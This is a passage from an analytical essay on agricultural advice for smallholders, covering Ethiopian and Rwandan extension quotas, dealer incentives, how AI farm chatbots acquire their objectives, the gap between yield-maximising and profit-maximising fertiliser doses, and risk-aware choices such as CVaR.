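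A crude metric also matters less when nearly everyone can use the same advice. Kenya's older extension service was disorganised, but it began promoting hybrid maize in 1965, and by 1977 half the country's smallholders were growing it. Anderson and Feder cite a review of 289 studies of agricultural research and extension, in which the median annual return on extension spending was 58%. They warn that much of the underlying data is poor, and later research can change such figures substantially, as it did with the Kenyan estimate.

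Even in the 1997 evaluation, Gautam judged extension by farm productivity and didn't try to measure its effects on household welfare, because too many other things had affected welfare. If a team with three rounds of household surveys had to use a proxy, a district manager was unlikely to do better.

### State targets in Ethiopia and Rwanda

Governments often have their own plans for farming, and the extension agent's job is then to get farmers to carry them out. Ethiopia built the largest and fastest-growing extension programme in Africa. *The Political Economy of Agricultural Extension Policy in Ethiopia* (Berhanu and Poulton, 2014) argues that the government wanted both economic growth and political control from the programme, and that these aims conflicted.

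*A view of a bureaucratic developmental state* (Planel, 2014) describes how this worked in the villages, based on interviews with 170 farmers and 73 local officials. The programme centred on a package of fertiliser, improved seed and recommended practices. The national five-year plan set a target of 6% annual growth in the number of farmers using such inputs. Officials in Wolaita, in the south, raised the target to 15%.

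A month or two before ploughing, officials called farmers to meetings to promote the package. Agents then spent two to four weeks going from house to house. They had to sign up the previous year's buyers again and find enough new ones to fill their quota. Each farmer signed a form for a quantity of fertiliser, often without knowing the final price. Agents still short of their quota kept adding names and sent their managers weekly reports on how many they had found.

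Planel found that agents signed farmers up whether or not they needed the package or could pay for it. The service measured soil fertility by fertiliser use, so agents got no credit for teaching mulching or mixed planting, even where these were cheaper ways to keep the soil fertile. During one set of interviews, a supervisor prompted the agents to report that "*hulum*", meaning everyone, used fertiliser in each locality.

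The barley growers of Wortej, in the northern highlands, told Planel that the fertiliser "burned the soil" and that they wouldn't want it even for free. They complained at a meeting and then in writing, but the local chairman, who was supposed to pass their letter to the agriculture office, refused to take it. They were still on the list and buying fertiliser, so by the programme's measure they were successes. Elsewhere, farmers who had to buy more than they needed sold the surplus, so sales weren't even a good measure of how much fertiliser went on the fields.

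Feedback from farmers didn't correct this. At one meeting in Tigray, farmers said they were happy with the fertiliser but complained that the price had gone up. The report to the district included only the praise. The district then received more fertiliser than expected, and the farmers had to buy more than they had ordered.

Farmers could hardly refuse the package. Officials threatened reluctant farmers with the loss of their land or food aid, and farmers went to prison for failing to repay fertiliser loans. Planel didn't measure how common these threats and imprisonments were, and the fieldwork ended in 2012. Growers of cash crops such as onions were generally satisfied with the package, and one of their complaints was that there wasn't enough fertiliser.

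Rwanda's targets covered the choice of crop as well. Under its Crop Intensification Programme, the government decided which crops each region should grow and supplied approved seed and subsidised fertiliser. Local officials had to meet performance targets called *imihigo*. Farmers who didn't comply could be fined or lose their land.

By the official figures, the programme did very well. Between 2007 and 2011, the share of households using the supplied seed rose from 3% to 40%, and fertiliser use rose from 8 to 23 kg per hectare. Output of the six priority food crops beat its targets. The national poverty rate fell from 57% in 2006 to 45% in 2011.

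Dawson, Martin and Sikor (2016), in *Green Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found different results in the mountainous west, where they interviewed 165 households in eight villages in 2011 and 2012. They grouped the households by land, livestock, housing and work. The table leaves out six households that didn't fit the three main groups.

| | Landless labourers (56) | Resource-poor workers (63) | Better-off farmers (40) |
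|---|---|---|---|
| Went without food at least one day a month | 75% | 27% | 13% |
| Began using chemical fertiliser | 16% | 30% | 53% |
| Took bank credit | 4% | 14% | 28% |
| Land holding grew over ten years | 2% | 14% | 38% |
| Land holding shrank over ten years | 36% | 21% | 33% |

The better-off were much more likely to use the new inputs and to gain land, though a third of them lost some. But the table can't show how much of this the programme caused. The changes cover about ten years, and the programme only began to affect these villages in 2010. Food prices were also rising, and the cost of compulsory health insurance tripled in 2011. Dawson and colleagues had no similar villages outside the programme for comparison.

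Farmers' comments about the crops are better evidence. Many had to grow maize, although they thought sweet potato, banana or taro would produce more and leave them less exposed to food shortages. One said they used to plant beans and cassava together, with maize growing too, and eat the beans while the cassava ripened. With only one crop, the household went hungry soon after eating the harvest.

The six approved crops made up only 30% of Rwanda's food production in 2008. If a district replaced sweet potatoes with maize, its results for these crops would include the maize it gained but not the sweet potatoes it lost. The official gains and the villagers' losses can therefore both be real, as in the example of the household with 100 days of labour, where the maize score keeps rising as the vegetable garden disappears.

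### Advisers who sell things

Neither programme depended on anyone making a profit from the advice. Anderson and Feder think that information closely tied to a purchased input is generally best left to the private sector, even though dealers profit from the advice they give. A company that sells a new seed has good reason to explain how to grow it, and doesn't need government funding to do so.

The dealer's incentive can hurt the farmer once she has bought enough fertiliser. At the Burkina Faso prices, a 50 kg bag of urea costs 19,000 francs and has to add about 152 kg of maize to pay for itself. Suppose one more bag would add only 100 kg, worth 12,500 francs, and the dealer keeps 5% of the price. If he persuades her to buy it by telling her, truthfully, that it will raise her yield, he makes 950 francs and she loses 6,500.

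A dealer also wants customers to come back next year, which gives him a reason not to sell them something useless. This incentive works best against mistakes a farmer can see, such as seed that doesn't germinate. Because yields vary with the weather, she probably won't notice that her last bag added 100 kg of maize instead of 152. The dealer earns nothing from advice to sow a month earlier or to spread manure she already has, so he has little reason to give it.

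Public agents can have the same incentive. Anderson and Feder describe agents who neglect their advisory work to promote inputs for a commission. Moving advice into the public sector doesn't remove the conflict of interest if staff can still earn commissions.

Under reforms that followed its 2018 food and farming law, France required companies to choose, from January 2021, between selling pesticides and advising farmers on their use. In August 2025, another law relaxed this separation for distributors.

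Separation removes the commission, but someone still has to pay the adviser. If farmers pay, they can choose the topic and go elsewhere when the advice is bad, which brings the adviser's interests much closer to theirs. Anderson and Feder expect this advice to be better, but they also expect poorer farmers to buy less of it, and suggest public subsidies for small farmers. In Kenya, many farmers said they would pay for extension, but they offered well below what the government was spending on it. They also wanted far fewer visits than the programme had planned. Managers who counted visits had no reason to ask how many farmers wanted.

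### Where a chatbot gets its objective

The optimisers that ran in crop simulators had formulas that anyone could read, but a chatbot such as FarmerChat usually has no such formula for ranking its recommendations. Instead, a series of decisions by its developers and funders largely determines what it recommends.

The documents an adviser draws on probably influence its metric most. Bharat-VISTAAR, for instance, inherits whatever goals lay behind India's official packages of practices. The range of topics the documents cover matters too. A farmer who asks how to earn more from her maize will get an answer about fertiliser if the library has ten manuals on fertiliser and none on storage or selling. Developers can fix this by adding documents on storage and selling.

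Developers also write standing instructions, which the language model receives along with each question. They might be to keep answers short, use only the approved documents and never recommend a banned product. Small differences in these instructions can change the advice, even with the same model and library. If told to "recommend the most effective approved treatment", the model will probably suggest the expensive insecticide to the farmer with fall armyworm in her maize. It might instead suggest spraying only the worst plants if the instruction is to "find out what the farmer can spend before recommending a treatment". The instructions are also the easiest place to fix a bad objective, since the change may take only a sentence.

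The language model has habits from its own training. AI companies commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to write more like the ones they preferred. These raters never see the harvest, so they judge whether an answer seems correct, clear and complete. Much of the effect is on tone, but a full spraying schedule may also look more helpful than advice to wait and check the leaves again on Friday, and a model that has learned this preference will recommend more spraying. Farmers' own ratings of answers have much the same problem.

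Developers then test the chatbot, often by comparing its answers with a key written by agronomists. Suppose the key gives the official recommendation for each of 100 test questions. Version A always states the official rate and gets 90 right. Version B does the same, except that on 30 of the questions it first asks what the farmer can afford, and the marking scheme counts these as wrong. Version B scores about 60, so the developers release version A. They have selected a chatbot that ignores the farmer's budget, without ever deciding that budgets don't matter. If they choose every update this way, the answer key works rather like a reward function.

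It is much weaker than the formulas in the simulators, however. A team may compare a few dozen versions of a chatbot, while an optimiser can try thousands of plans, and the chatbot can't recommend 19,920 kg of nitrogen if every document in its library gives 90. It is more likely to give ordinary official advice that takes little account of the farmer's circumstances.

Funders add another pressure by asking how many people a service reaches. Digital Green and the Indian government both publish counts of users and of questions or answers, the modern equivalent of counting visits. Bharat-VISTAAR's figures for its first five months work out at about 24 queries per farmer. Each farmer could have brought it 24 separate problems, or eight problems that each took three attempts to get a usable answer. The total would be the same in both cases, even though the service would be worse in the second.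 FarmerChat's suggested follow-up questions may well help farmers who don't know what to ask, but they also make it easy to raise the number of answers without solving more problems.

AI advisers are easier to monitor than training and visit was. A supervisor in 1985 couldn't listen to every conversation with farmers, but a chatbot can record all of its own. Its developers can see when a farmer asked for something cheaper and got the same recommendation again. A chatbot also can't imprison farmers for refusing fertiliser. Its records end with the conversation, though, so developers still have to follow up with farmers to learn about the harvest.

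Sales can influence chatbots too. Companies that sell seed and pesticides, such as Bayer and Syngenta, have built AI tools for farmers and their advisers. A company's chatbot could favour its own products without secret instructions to do so. If it answers only from the company's own labels and trial results, an accurate answer to "What kills this caterpillar?" will name one of the company's insecticides and leave out a rival's cheaper spray or a method that needs no spray.

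The bias depends on what the owner sells. A machinery company with a sprayer that targets individual weeds benefits from advice to use less herbicide, provided the farmer buys the sprayer. A non-profit's advice can also be biased. Digital Green's plan to have FarmerChat compare fertiliser prices and help with purchases could save farmers money. But if sellers paid a commission on each bag, the service would also have a dealer's incentive to sell more fertiliser.

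### When the farmer's goals shouldn't decide everything

Some of the goals that compete with the farmer's are good ones, and a system that serves them is not necessarily misspecified. Nitrate from a field can end up in a neighbour's drinking water, and advice that only maximises the farmer's income will ignore it. Anderson and Feder give soil conservation as a reason why a fully private advice market may be inefficient. The researchers who made simulated fertiliser ten times as expensive in CropGym had a similar concern.

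A government also has to think about people who buy their food. In the Rwandan villages, these included most of the landless labourers. A bigger national harvest could help them by lowering prices, but a farmer deciding how much maize to grow has no particular reason to consider this.

But a public goal doesn't justify any amount of extra production. The bag of urea that lost the farmer 6,500 francs added 100 kg of maize to the national supply, but it cost 19,000 francs, or 190 francs per kilogram of maize, when maize sold for 125. This makes sense if imports are unreliable or much more expensive. Otherwise, the country would do better to buy the maize. If the government does want it grown at home, it can pay the farmer the 6,500 francs, so that she loses nothing by using the larger dose and an adviser can honestly recommend it.

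Without such a payment, the adviser is asking the farmer to fund a public goal, and the farmer should at least know that. An agent or a chatbot could tell her which fertiliser dose earns her the most, and which one the government prefers and why. Ethiopia and Rwanda instead relied on quotas, threats and fines, and much of the cost fell on households that could barely feed themselves. According to Berhanu and Poulton, Ethiopia's programme was also partly meant to win elections, and farmers have no obligation to buy fertiliser for that purpose.

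## Yield and profit

The fertiliser dose that grows the most maize is usually larger than the one that earns the farmer the most money, and buying the larger dose can turn a profit on fertiliser into a loss.

### Two different best doses

The maximum yield is the largest harvest a field can produce when the farmer adds more of one input and changes nothing else. The most profitable yield is the harvest at the dose where the value of the crop minus the cost of the input is highest. A made-up response curve for maize shows why they differ:

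Y = 1,500 + 20N − 0.1N²

Y is the yield and N is the amount of nitrogen, both in kilograms per hectare. Yield rises steeply at first and then levels off, a pattern that Science Societies also describes for maize in the American Midwest. Yield peaks at 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare and falls with any more.

On the curve, one more kilogram of nitrogen adds about 20 − 0.2N kg of maize, where N is the amount already applied. The first kilogram adds about 20 kg, the fiftieth about 10 and the hundredth almost nothing. At the Burkina Faso prices, a kilogram of nitrogen has to add 6.6 kg of maize to pay for itself. The economically optimal rate is therefore 67 kg, where 20 − 0.2N falls to 6.6. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's extension service, teaches the same stopping rule for any farm investment.

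| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Extra maize (kg/ha) | Value of extra maize (francs) | Cost of nitrogen (francs) | Net gain (francs) | Rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 360 | 45,000 | 16,520 | 28,480 | 172% |
| 40 | 640 | 80,000 | 33,040 | 46,960 | 142% |
| 67 | 891 | 111,390 | 55,340 | 56,050 | 101% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 82,600 | 42,400 | 51% |
| 120 | 960 | 120,000 | 99,120 | 20,880 | 21% |

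A farmer who increases nitrogen from 67 to 100 kg harvests another 109 kg of maize, worth about 13,600 francs, but pays about 27,300 francs for the extra nitrogen. A reward function based only on yield would still score 100 kg higher than 67 kg.

The last column shows the rate of return, which is the net gain divided by the cost. It is highest at 20 kg, where the farmer earns only about half as much as she would at 67 kg. Each further kilogram earns less than the one before, which lowers the rate, but the net gain keeps growing as long as each kilogram earns more than it costs. An adviser that maximised the rate of return would therefore recommend a tiny dose, which would also be wrong for most farmers. The rate is more useful to a farmer who is short of cash and has other things to spend it on.

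The most profitable dose also depends on prices, unlike the highest-yielding dose. If the price of nitrogen doubled, the most profitable dose on this curve would fall from 67 kg to 34 kg. A farmer who stayed at 67 kg would gain only about 700 francs, and one who used 100 kg would lose about 40,000.

Real prices have moved by more than that. *Fertilizer, soil health, and economic shocks*, by Abay, Chamberlin and colleagues, reports that the World Bank's fertiliser price index rose from 72 in January 2020 to 294 in April 2022, then fell to 120 by December 2024. The index climbed again after the Strait of Hormuz closed, and by April 2026 it was at its highest level since October 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026). Urea prices then softened in the autumn, and stronger grain prices helped make fertiliser more affordable,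 though IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) expected supplies to stay tight. A printed list of recommendations can't keep up with these changes. An AI adviser could check prices every week, but that only helps if its objective includes prices.

Agronomists have known how to do these calculations since at least 1976, when the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) published a training manual on the subject. The revised edition, *From Agronomic Data to Farmer Recommendations* (1988), tells researchers to run trials on farmers' own fields, include the farmers' current practice as one of the treatments, and compare costs as well as harvests.

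One of its examples compares weeding by hand with using a herbicide. The trial yields are 2,000 kg per hectare with hand weeding and 2,400 kg with the herbicide. The researchers cut both by 10% because they expect farmers to get lower yields than the trial. The herbicide then adds 360 kg per hectare, worth $720. It costs $600, including the labour to apply it, while hand weeding costs $400, so the farmer is $520 per hectare better off with the herbicide.

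### The Kenyan fertiliser trials

Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended hybrid maize seed and fertiliser because they had raised yields by 40 to 100% on experimental farms. In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested whether the combination was profitable on ordinary farms in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya.

The researchers ran six trials over three years from July 2000 with the Dutch charity International Child Support. They picked farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools. On each farm, a field officer measured out three neighbouring plots of 30 square metres, each less than 1% of the farmer's usual maize area.

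In the first trials, one randomly chosen plot got a top dressing of calcium ammonium nitrate, a nitrogen fertiliser, when the maize was knee high. Another got the ministry's full package, which added hybrid seed and a second fertiliser at planting. On the third plot, the farmer used traditional seed and no fertiliser. Later trials dropped the package and compared different amounts of top dressing. The official recommendation was one teaspoon per planting hole, although some extension agents recommended half a teaspoon.

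The charity paid for the inputs. Its staff helped apply them and harvest the maize, then weighed the maize from each plot. Farmers were to do everything else as usual, and they reported spending the same time weeding each plot. Duflo and colleagues therefore counted only the cost of fertiliser and seed.

The maize was valued at the price just before the next harvest, because most of these farmers ran out of their own maize and had to buy more. That price was 40 shillings for about 2 kg after the short rains and 25 shillings after the long rains. A farmer who sold straight after harvest would have earned less.

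The table gives the results, with standard errors in brackets. Annualised returns allow for the months between buying the inputs and eating the maize.

| Treatment | Plots | Mean yield gain | Median yield gain | Mean return over the season | Median return over the season | Annualised return, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 112 | 28.1% (6.8) | 8.9% | 4.8% (38.8) | −27.7% | 8.4% / −42.6% |
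| ½ teaspoon | 202 | 47.6% (6.1) | 24.3% | 36.0% (16.9) | 23.9% | 69.5% / 44.4% |
| 1 teaspoon | 274 | 63.1% (8.2) | 30.6% | −10.8% (8.4) | −16.9% | −17.8% / −27.3% |
| Full official package | 85 | 90.6% (15.4) | 48.7% | −38.9% (10.4) | −49.4% | −48.2% / −59.7% |

An adviser choosing between these treatments by yield would pick the official package, which lost the most money. The half-teaspoon treatment had the best return and was the only one that made money on the median plot. The median is well below the mean for every treatment, so a minority of plots did much better than the rest.

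The package results come from only 85 plots in the first two seasons. A loss of 39% with a standard error of about 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance differences between plots, but the weather in those two seasons could have been unusual. Duflo and colleagues also note that the package may be profitable for farmers who can provide other inputs that help the seed and fertiliser work better. Most of the other doubts count against the package, since these farmers had expert help and the calculation used a high maize price. Maize would have had to be about 64% more expensive than that for the package to break even on average. A teaspoon of top dressing alone would have needed only a 12% increase, so that recommendation was much closer to being right.

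If returns diminish as the dose rises, the smallest dose should have the highest rate of return, but a quarter teaspoon had a lower mean return than half a teaspoon and a negative median. Its standard error is 39 percentage points, so its true return could easily be higher than the 36% for half a teaspoon. The trials support a moderate dose over a large one but provide little evidence on whether a smaller dose would be better still.

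The formula printed in the paper subtracts the cost of the inputs twice, but the researchers' income estimates fit the usual definition of returns, net gain divided by cost. If they had used the printed formula, the true returns would all be 100 percentage points higher, and even the package would have been profitable. They calculate that half a teaspoon of fertiliser would earn an average farmer, with 0.93 acres of maize, about 1,100 shillings after paying for the fertiliser. This is more than a month's farm wages, and her harvest without fertiliser was worth about 8,000 shillings.

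A farmer who gains 1,100 shillings at a 36% return from half a teaspoon of fertiliser has spent about 3,000. A full teaspoon would cost about 6,000 and, at a return of −10.8%, lose her around 650. If the full teaspoon returned 25% instead, she would make about 1,500 shillings, more than from half a teaspoon despite the lower rate of return.

### Rice growers in Mali

The Kenyan farmers were told not to change anything else, but normally a farmer who puts more fertiliser on a field may also spend more on weeding it. Beaman, Karlan and colleagues (2013), in *Profitability of Fertilizer*, gave free fertiliser to women growing rice in southern Mali and let them decide how to use it.

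In 2010, the experiment randomly assigned 383 women in 23 villages to three groups: 135 got the full recommended amount of fertiliser for their plot, 123 got half that amount and 125 got none. The women who got fertiliser also received a 30-minute explanation but no further help. The average rice plot was 0.22 hectares. Women given the full amount used about 70% of the fertiliser.

Rice output rose by 17% in the half-dose group and 31% in the full-dose group. In the full-dose group, the extra rice was worth about 11,050 CFA francs per woman. But the women also spent about 1,000 francs more on herbicide and 2,350 more on hired labour. The total value of their inputs, including the fertiliser they used, rose by about 11,450 francs. Profit fell by an estimated 116 francs, which is practically zero.

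When Beaman and colleagues subtracted only the cost of fertiliser, as the Kenyan study did, their estimate became a gain of 2,936 francs, still too small to distinguish from zero. A calculation can easily make fertiliser look more profitable by leaving out the other spending that comes with it.

The experiment doesn't show that fertiliser was unprofitable. The 90% confidence interval for the return on the full dose runs from −48% to 46%, which includes the 36% return on half a teaspoon of fertiliser in Kenya. Beaman and colleagues also valued the rice at harvest-time prices, which are usually lower than the late-season prices used in the Kenyan calculation.

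A sample of almost 400 women farmers was large enough to measure the effect on output but not on profit, which varied far too much among them. An AI service that learned from its users' results would have the same difficulty, so its developers would have a practical reason to judge advice by yield even if they cared about profit.

### How much of the yield gap is worth closing

Policymakers often discuss African farming in terms of a yield gap. The ecological yield gap is the difference between what farmers harvest and what their soil, weather and the available technology would allow. For maize in sub-Saharan Africa, it averages about 5.9 tonnes per hectare, more than three times the average harvest of 1.7 tonnes. The economic yield gap, the difference between the current harvest and the most profitable one, is about a quarter as large. An adviser that tried to close the whole ecological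 gap would lead most farmers to use far more fertiliser than is profitable.

The one-quarter figure averages two quite different estimates. A machine-learning model fitted to 12,081 maize trial results puts the economic gap at 2.3 tonnes, or 39% of the ecological gap. A rule-based model of soil nutrients puts it at 0.8 tonnes, or 14%. The first estimate is probably too high, because researchers tend to run trials on good land with careful management. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of labour. Closing even the smaller gap would raise the average harvest by almost half, so there is plenty of room for profitable advice.

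Prices explain much of the difference between the two gaps. On average, a kilogram of nitrogen in the region costs as much as 11 kg of maize. At that price, the most profitable dose on the made-up curve would be 45 kg, less than half the dose that gives the highest yield.

Newer work also finds that official fertilizer doses are often too high to earn much profit. *Mapping expected returns to fertilizer investments across Sub-Saharan Africa* (Gebrekidan and Chamberlin, 2025) combines maize trials with local soil, climate and price data to predict returns by location. It predicts that commonly recommended doses will earn little or lose money in many areas, while other areas have consistently high potential. The most profitable doses differed systematically from the recommended ones.

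Farmers would often profit from using more fertiliser than they do now, even where the official recommendation exceeds the most profitable dose. In one district, for example, farmers might use 10 kg when the most profitable dose is 40 kg and the official one is 90 kg. *Maize yield responsiveness and profitability of fertilizer* (Ragasa, Takeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses national survey data from six countries. An extra kilogram of nitrogen added 15 to 20 kg of maize in Ghana and Uganda, but only 4 to 7 kg in most of the others. At market prices, using more fertiliser would be profitable in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, but not in Malawi or Tanzania.

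These conclusions can also go out of date. The World Bank's *Is Increasing Inorganic Fertilizer Use in Sub-Saharan Africa Profitable?* had found that fertiliser on maize wasn't profitable for most Nigerian farmers, because yields responded weakly and transport was expensive. Better prices may explain part of the difference. Ragasa and colleagues found that fertiliser generally became cheaper relative to maize between 2010 and 2023, although its relative price jumped in several countries, including Nigeria, in 2022.

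### What the extra maize is worth

To maximise profit, an adviser has to put a price on the harvest, and the right price depends on what the household does with the crop. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a trial of about 2,000 households in 113 villages in Malawi during the 2024–25 season. Some households got a fertiliser recommendation based on a soil test of one plot, others got the recommendation and a voucher worth 170,000 kwacha (about $100) for any fertiliser, and the rest got neither.

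The recommendation alone had no detectable effect on fertiliser use or yields. With the voucher, the maize harvest on the plot rose by 151 kg, or 19%. Sold at harvest at the typical farm price of 750 kwacha per kilogram, the extra maize was worth about 113,000 kwacha, far less than the voucher. It would have matched the voucher's value at 1,126 kwacha per kilogram. Shop prices later rose to 1,360, so the extra maize was worth more than the voucher to a household that would otherwise have bought maize then.

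The voucher still raised the households' profit by about 190,000 kwacha. Roughly half of that gain came from spending less of their own money on inputs, so it is weak evidence on whether fertiliser is profitable.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra fertiliser paid for itself. The voucher could buy about 75 kg, but fertiliser use on the plot rose by only about 30 kg. At the same price per kilogram, those 30 kg cost about 68,000 kwacha, well below the value of the extra maize even at the farm price. The calculation ignores the households' own labour, though, and they had usually chosen their main plot for the test. They got about 5 kg of maize per extra kilogram of fertiliser, compared with 2 to 3 kg in earlier reviews of Malawi's subsidy programme. At these prices, each kilogram of fertiliser has to add about 3 kg of maize to break even, so it might well not pay for itself on a more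 ordinary plot.

### Why advice to raise yields can still help

Yield and profit often rise together at low doses, and many farmers use no fertiliser. In the Kenyan sample, only 37% of farmers had ever used it, and 24% had used it in the previous year. Advice to start with half a teaspoon would have raised the average farmer's profit, even if the adviser aimed only to increase yield.

Farmers' caution can also correct for an excessive recommendation. According to CIMMYT's manual, farmers tend to change their practices gradually and adopt parts of a package before the whole. A Kenyan farmer who heard "one teaspoon" and tried half would have had the best of the four treatments, while one who followed the ministry's package exactly would have done worst.

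This defence of yield advice works only where a moderate dose is profitable, which may not be true in much of Malawi or Tanzania without a subsidy. Farmers must also guess how much of the advice to ignore. Assefa and colleagues criticise recommendations that aim only for the agronomic optimum because farmers who can't follow them in full have no way to set priorities. The researchers suggest ranking products by how much each would add. For the Kenyan farmers, a simpler change, halving the dose from one teaspoon, would have turned an average loss into a profit.

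## Risk and bad years

A fertiliser dose that earns a good profit on average can still leave a family short of food in the year it fails. The Kenyan and Malian trials averaged results across many plots, but a smallholder relies on one farm for food every year.

Gautron, Baudry and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers*, compare a field that yields 3,000 kg of maize per hectare every year with one that yields 5,000 kg in half the years and 1,000 kg in the other half. Both fields average 3,000 kg, but Gautron and colleagues expect farmers to prefer the steady one.

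Suppose a family farms half a hectare and eats 1,000 kg of maize a year. The steady field yields 1,500 kg, so the family sells 500. With the variable field, the family sells 1,500 kg in a good year, but in a bad year it harvests only 500 kg and has to buy another 500. Bad weather usually hits the neighbours as well, so suppose maize costs 100 francs a kilogram in good years and 200 in bad ones. Over one good year and one bad year, the family nets 150,000 francs with the steady field and 50,000 with the variable one.

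An adviser could account for this difference by valuing each harvest at that year's price. But average profit would still not show whether the family has 100,000 francs to spend on maize in the bad year. Without that money, the family has to borrow, sell an animal or eat less.

### Risk aversion, safety-first choice and CVaR

Economists call a farmer risk averse if she would accept a lower average in return for more certainty. They usually model this with a utility function, a formula for how much an outcome is worth to her, in which each extra kilogram adds less than the one before. With a square-root function, the variable field is worth

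½√5,000 + ½√1,000 ≈ 51.2

which is the square root of about 2,618. This farmer would be equally happy with a certain harvest of 2,618 kg, so she would give up 382 kg, or 13% of her average harvest, to get rid of the uncertainty.

Safety-first choice starts from a minimum, such as the harvest a family needs to eat and pay its debts. The farmer may pick the plan with the smallest chance of falling below that minimum, or she may rule out any plan where the chance is too high and pick the most profitable of the rest. If her minimum is 1,500 kg per hectare, the variable field falls short half the time and the steady one never does. But if she needs 4,000 kg to keep her land, only the variable field has any chance of producing enough, so a safety-first farmer in serious trouble may gamble on it.

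Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst stated share of cases. For a harvest X and a share α,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ q_α]

where E means the average and q_α is the harvest that separates the worst share α from the rest. At α = 20%, CVaR is the average harvest in the worst fifth of seasons. At α = 100%, it is the ordinary average.

CVaR takes account of how bad the bad years are. Suppose two maize varieties both fall below a family's minimum one year in five, but in those years the first falls short by 50 kg and the second fails completely. A safety-first rule that counts only how often shortfalls occur rates them equally, while CVaR at 20% rates the first one higher.

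However, CVaR at a low α does not measure results outside the bad years. An adviser that maximised it with α at 20% would give up a tonne of maize in every good year to gain one more kilogram in the bad ones. Someone, preferably the farmer, therefore has to choose α with care.

### When to sow maize

In *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2021) show how this choice can change an AI system's advice. They used the DSSAT crop simulator to estimate yields of rainfed maize on shallow, sandy soil, which holds little water. They compared four sowing dates, 15 days apart, using a million simulated seasons.

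The two earliest dates did worse on every measure. The table compares the other two, 28 March and 12 April (days 87 and 102 of the year). The last row follows from the simulated averages.

| Average yield (kg/ha) | Day 87 | Day 102 | Gain from sowing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seasons | 3,629 | 3,586 | −43 |
| Worst 5% of seasons | 287 | 538 | 251 |
| Worst fifth | 1,059 | 1,515 | 456 |
| Worst four fifths | 3,074 | 3,120 | 46 |
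| Best fifth | 5,849 | 5,450 | −399 |

An optimiser that maximises average yield recommends day 87, for a gain of about 1%. With only the objective changed, to maximising CVaR at 20%, it recommends day 102, which raises the harvest in the worst fifth of seasons by 43%.

Day 102 is better even by CVaR at 80%, which Baudry and colleagues suggest for a farmer who grows for the market. Day 87 is better only if the largest harvests are counted in full. Its lead is then 43 kg, which a slight error in the simulator could reverse, while day 102's lead in bad seasons is ten times as large. For most smallholders with this soil, day 102 seems the better advice, unless they are too busy to sow in mid-April.

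The paper's main purpose was to design an algorithm that learns the best date by trying different dates. Over 10,000 simulated seasons at α = 20%, its choices fell short of the best date by an average of about 20 kg per hectare, compared with 102 kg for the better of two older algorithms. A single farmer can't wait 10,000 seasons, but a large group can learn together. In Gautron and colleagues' later simulation, 250 to 350 farmers in southern Mali tested nitrogen plans each year for 20 years. The algorithm moved them away from plans that did badly in the worst 30% of seasons. In most cases, this protected them from poor harvests better than a conventional trial that gave every plan an equal share of the fields.

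### Do poor farmers put safety first?

All this matters only if farmers care about bad years as much as these formulas assume. The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), a study of colonial Burma and Vietnam, that families close to hunger care more about avoiding ruin than about raising their average income. He called this attitude, together with village customs meant to guarantee everyone a minimum, the subsistence ethic.

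Scott used the safety-first principle to explain which rents peasants resented. Suppose a family harvests 1,500 kg and 500 kg in alternate years and needs 250 kg a year to live on. A fixed rent of 400 kg leaves the family with 100 kg in a bad year. A rent of 45% of the harvest takes 50 kg a year more on average, but leaves the family with 275 kg in a bad year. A family that puts safety first would choose the 45% rent.

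In *Rice and Risk* (1976), the economist James Roumasset tested safety-first models against the choices of rice farmers in the Philippines. He found little evidence that risk aversion explained how much fertiliser they used. Maximising average profit explained their choices about as well. Farmers who use less than the official dose can look cautious when the dose is too high, as it was in Kenya.

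Samuel Popkin replied to Scott in *The Rational Peasant* (1979), which also drew on Vietnam. Popkin described peasants as investors who gamble when they can afford to lose. He also thought villages protected their poor much less than Scott supposed, partly because people were reluctant to pay into schemes that others could exploit.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A safety-first farmer who is comfortably above her minimum behaves like one who maximises profit, because no sensible plan would take her below it. Roumasset's rice growers may have had that margin, while Scott wrote about families that didn't. It is hard to tell from farmers' choices alone whether fear of a bad year or lack of cash explains them, since those with the most to fear also tend to have the least cash. A better test is to reduce the risk they face and see whether they farm differently.

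### Free insurance in Ghana

Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2012), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, studied 502 maize-growing households in northern Ghana, where farming depends almost entirely on rain. The median farmer used no fertiliser or other chemicals, although local trials suggested that spending $60 an acre on fertiliser and the extra labour added $215 worth of crops. Asked why they didn't invest more, most farmers blamed a lack of money, but they also mentioned unpredictable rain.

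In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned 117 households to receive a cash grant of $85 per acre, 135 to receive free rainfall insurance, 95 to receive both, and 155 to receive neither. The insurance paid up to about $145 per acre if a nearby weather station recorded too many wet or dry days in a month. It paid nothing at planting time, so it should have helped farmers who weren't buying fertiliser because they were afraid of losing what they spent, but not those who simply had no cash.

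Insured farmers spent $266 (13%) more on growing their crops than the comparison group, according to J-PAL's *Examining Underinvestment in Agriculture*. They also farmed more land, a decision they had to make before any payout. The cash grant led farmers to buy more fertiliser but had little effect on their total spending. Karlan and colleagues conclude that uninsured risk, more than a lack of cash, was holding investment back.

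This supports Scott's view that poor farmers are cautious. It also supports Popkin's doubts about village protection, because free insurance wouldn't have led farmers to invest more if neighbours had already insured one another fully. However, even generous neighbours can't insure one another against a drought that hits everyone.

But the extra investment had no detectable effect on farm profits, even counting the insurance payouts. J-PAL notes that this result partly depends on how one values the family's own labour. The first season may also have been unusual, since 171 of the 230 insured farmers received a payout in July. The trial is therefore good evidence that risk affects how farmers invest, but it doesn't show that caution was costing them money.

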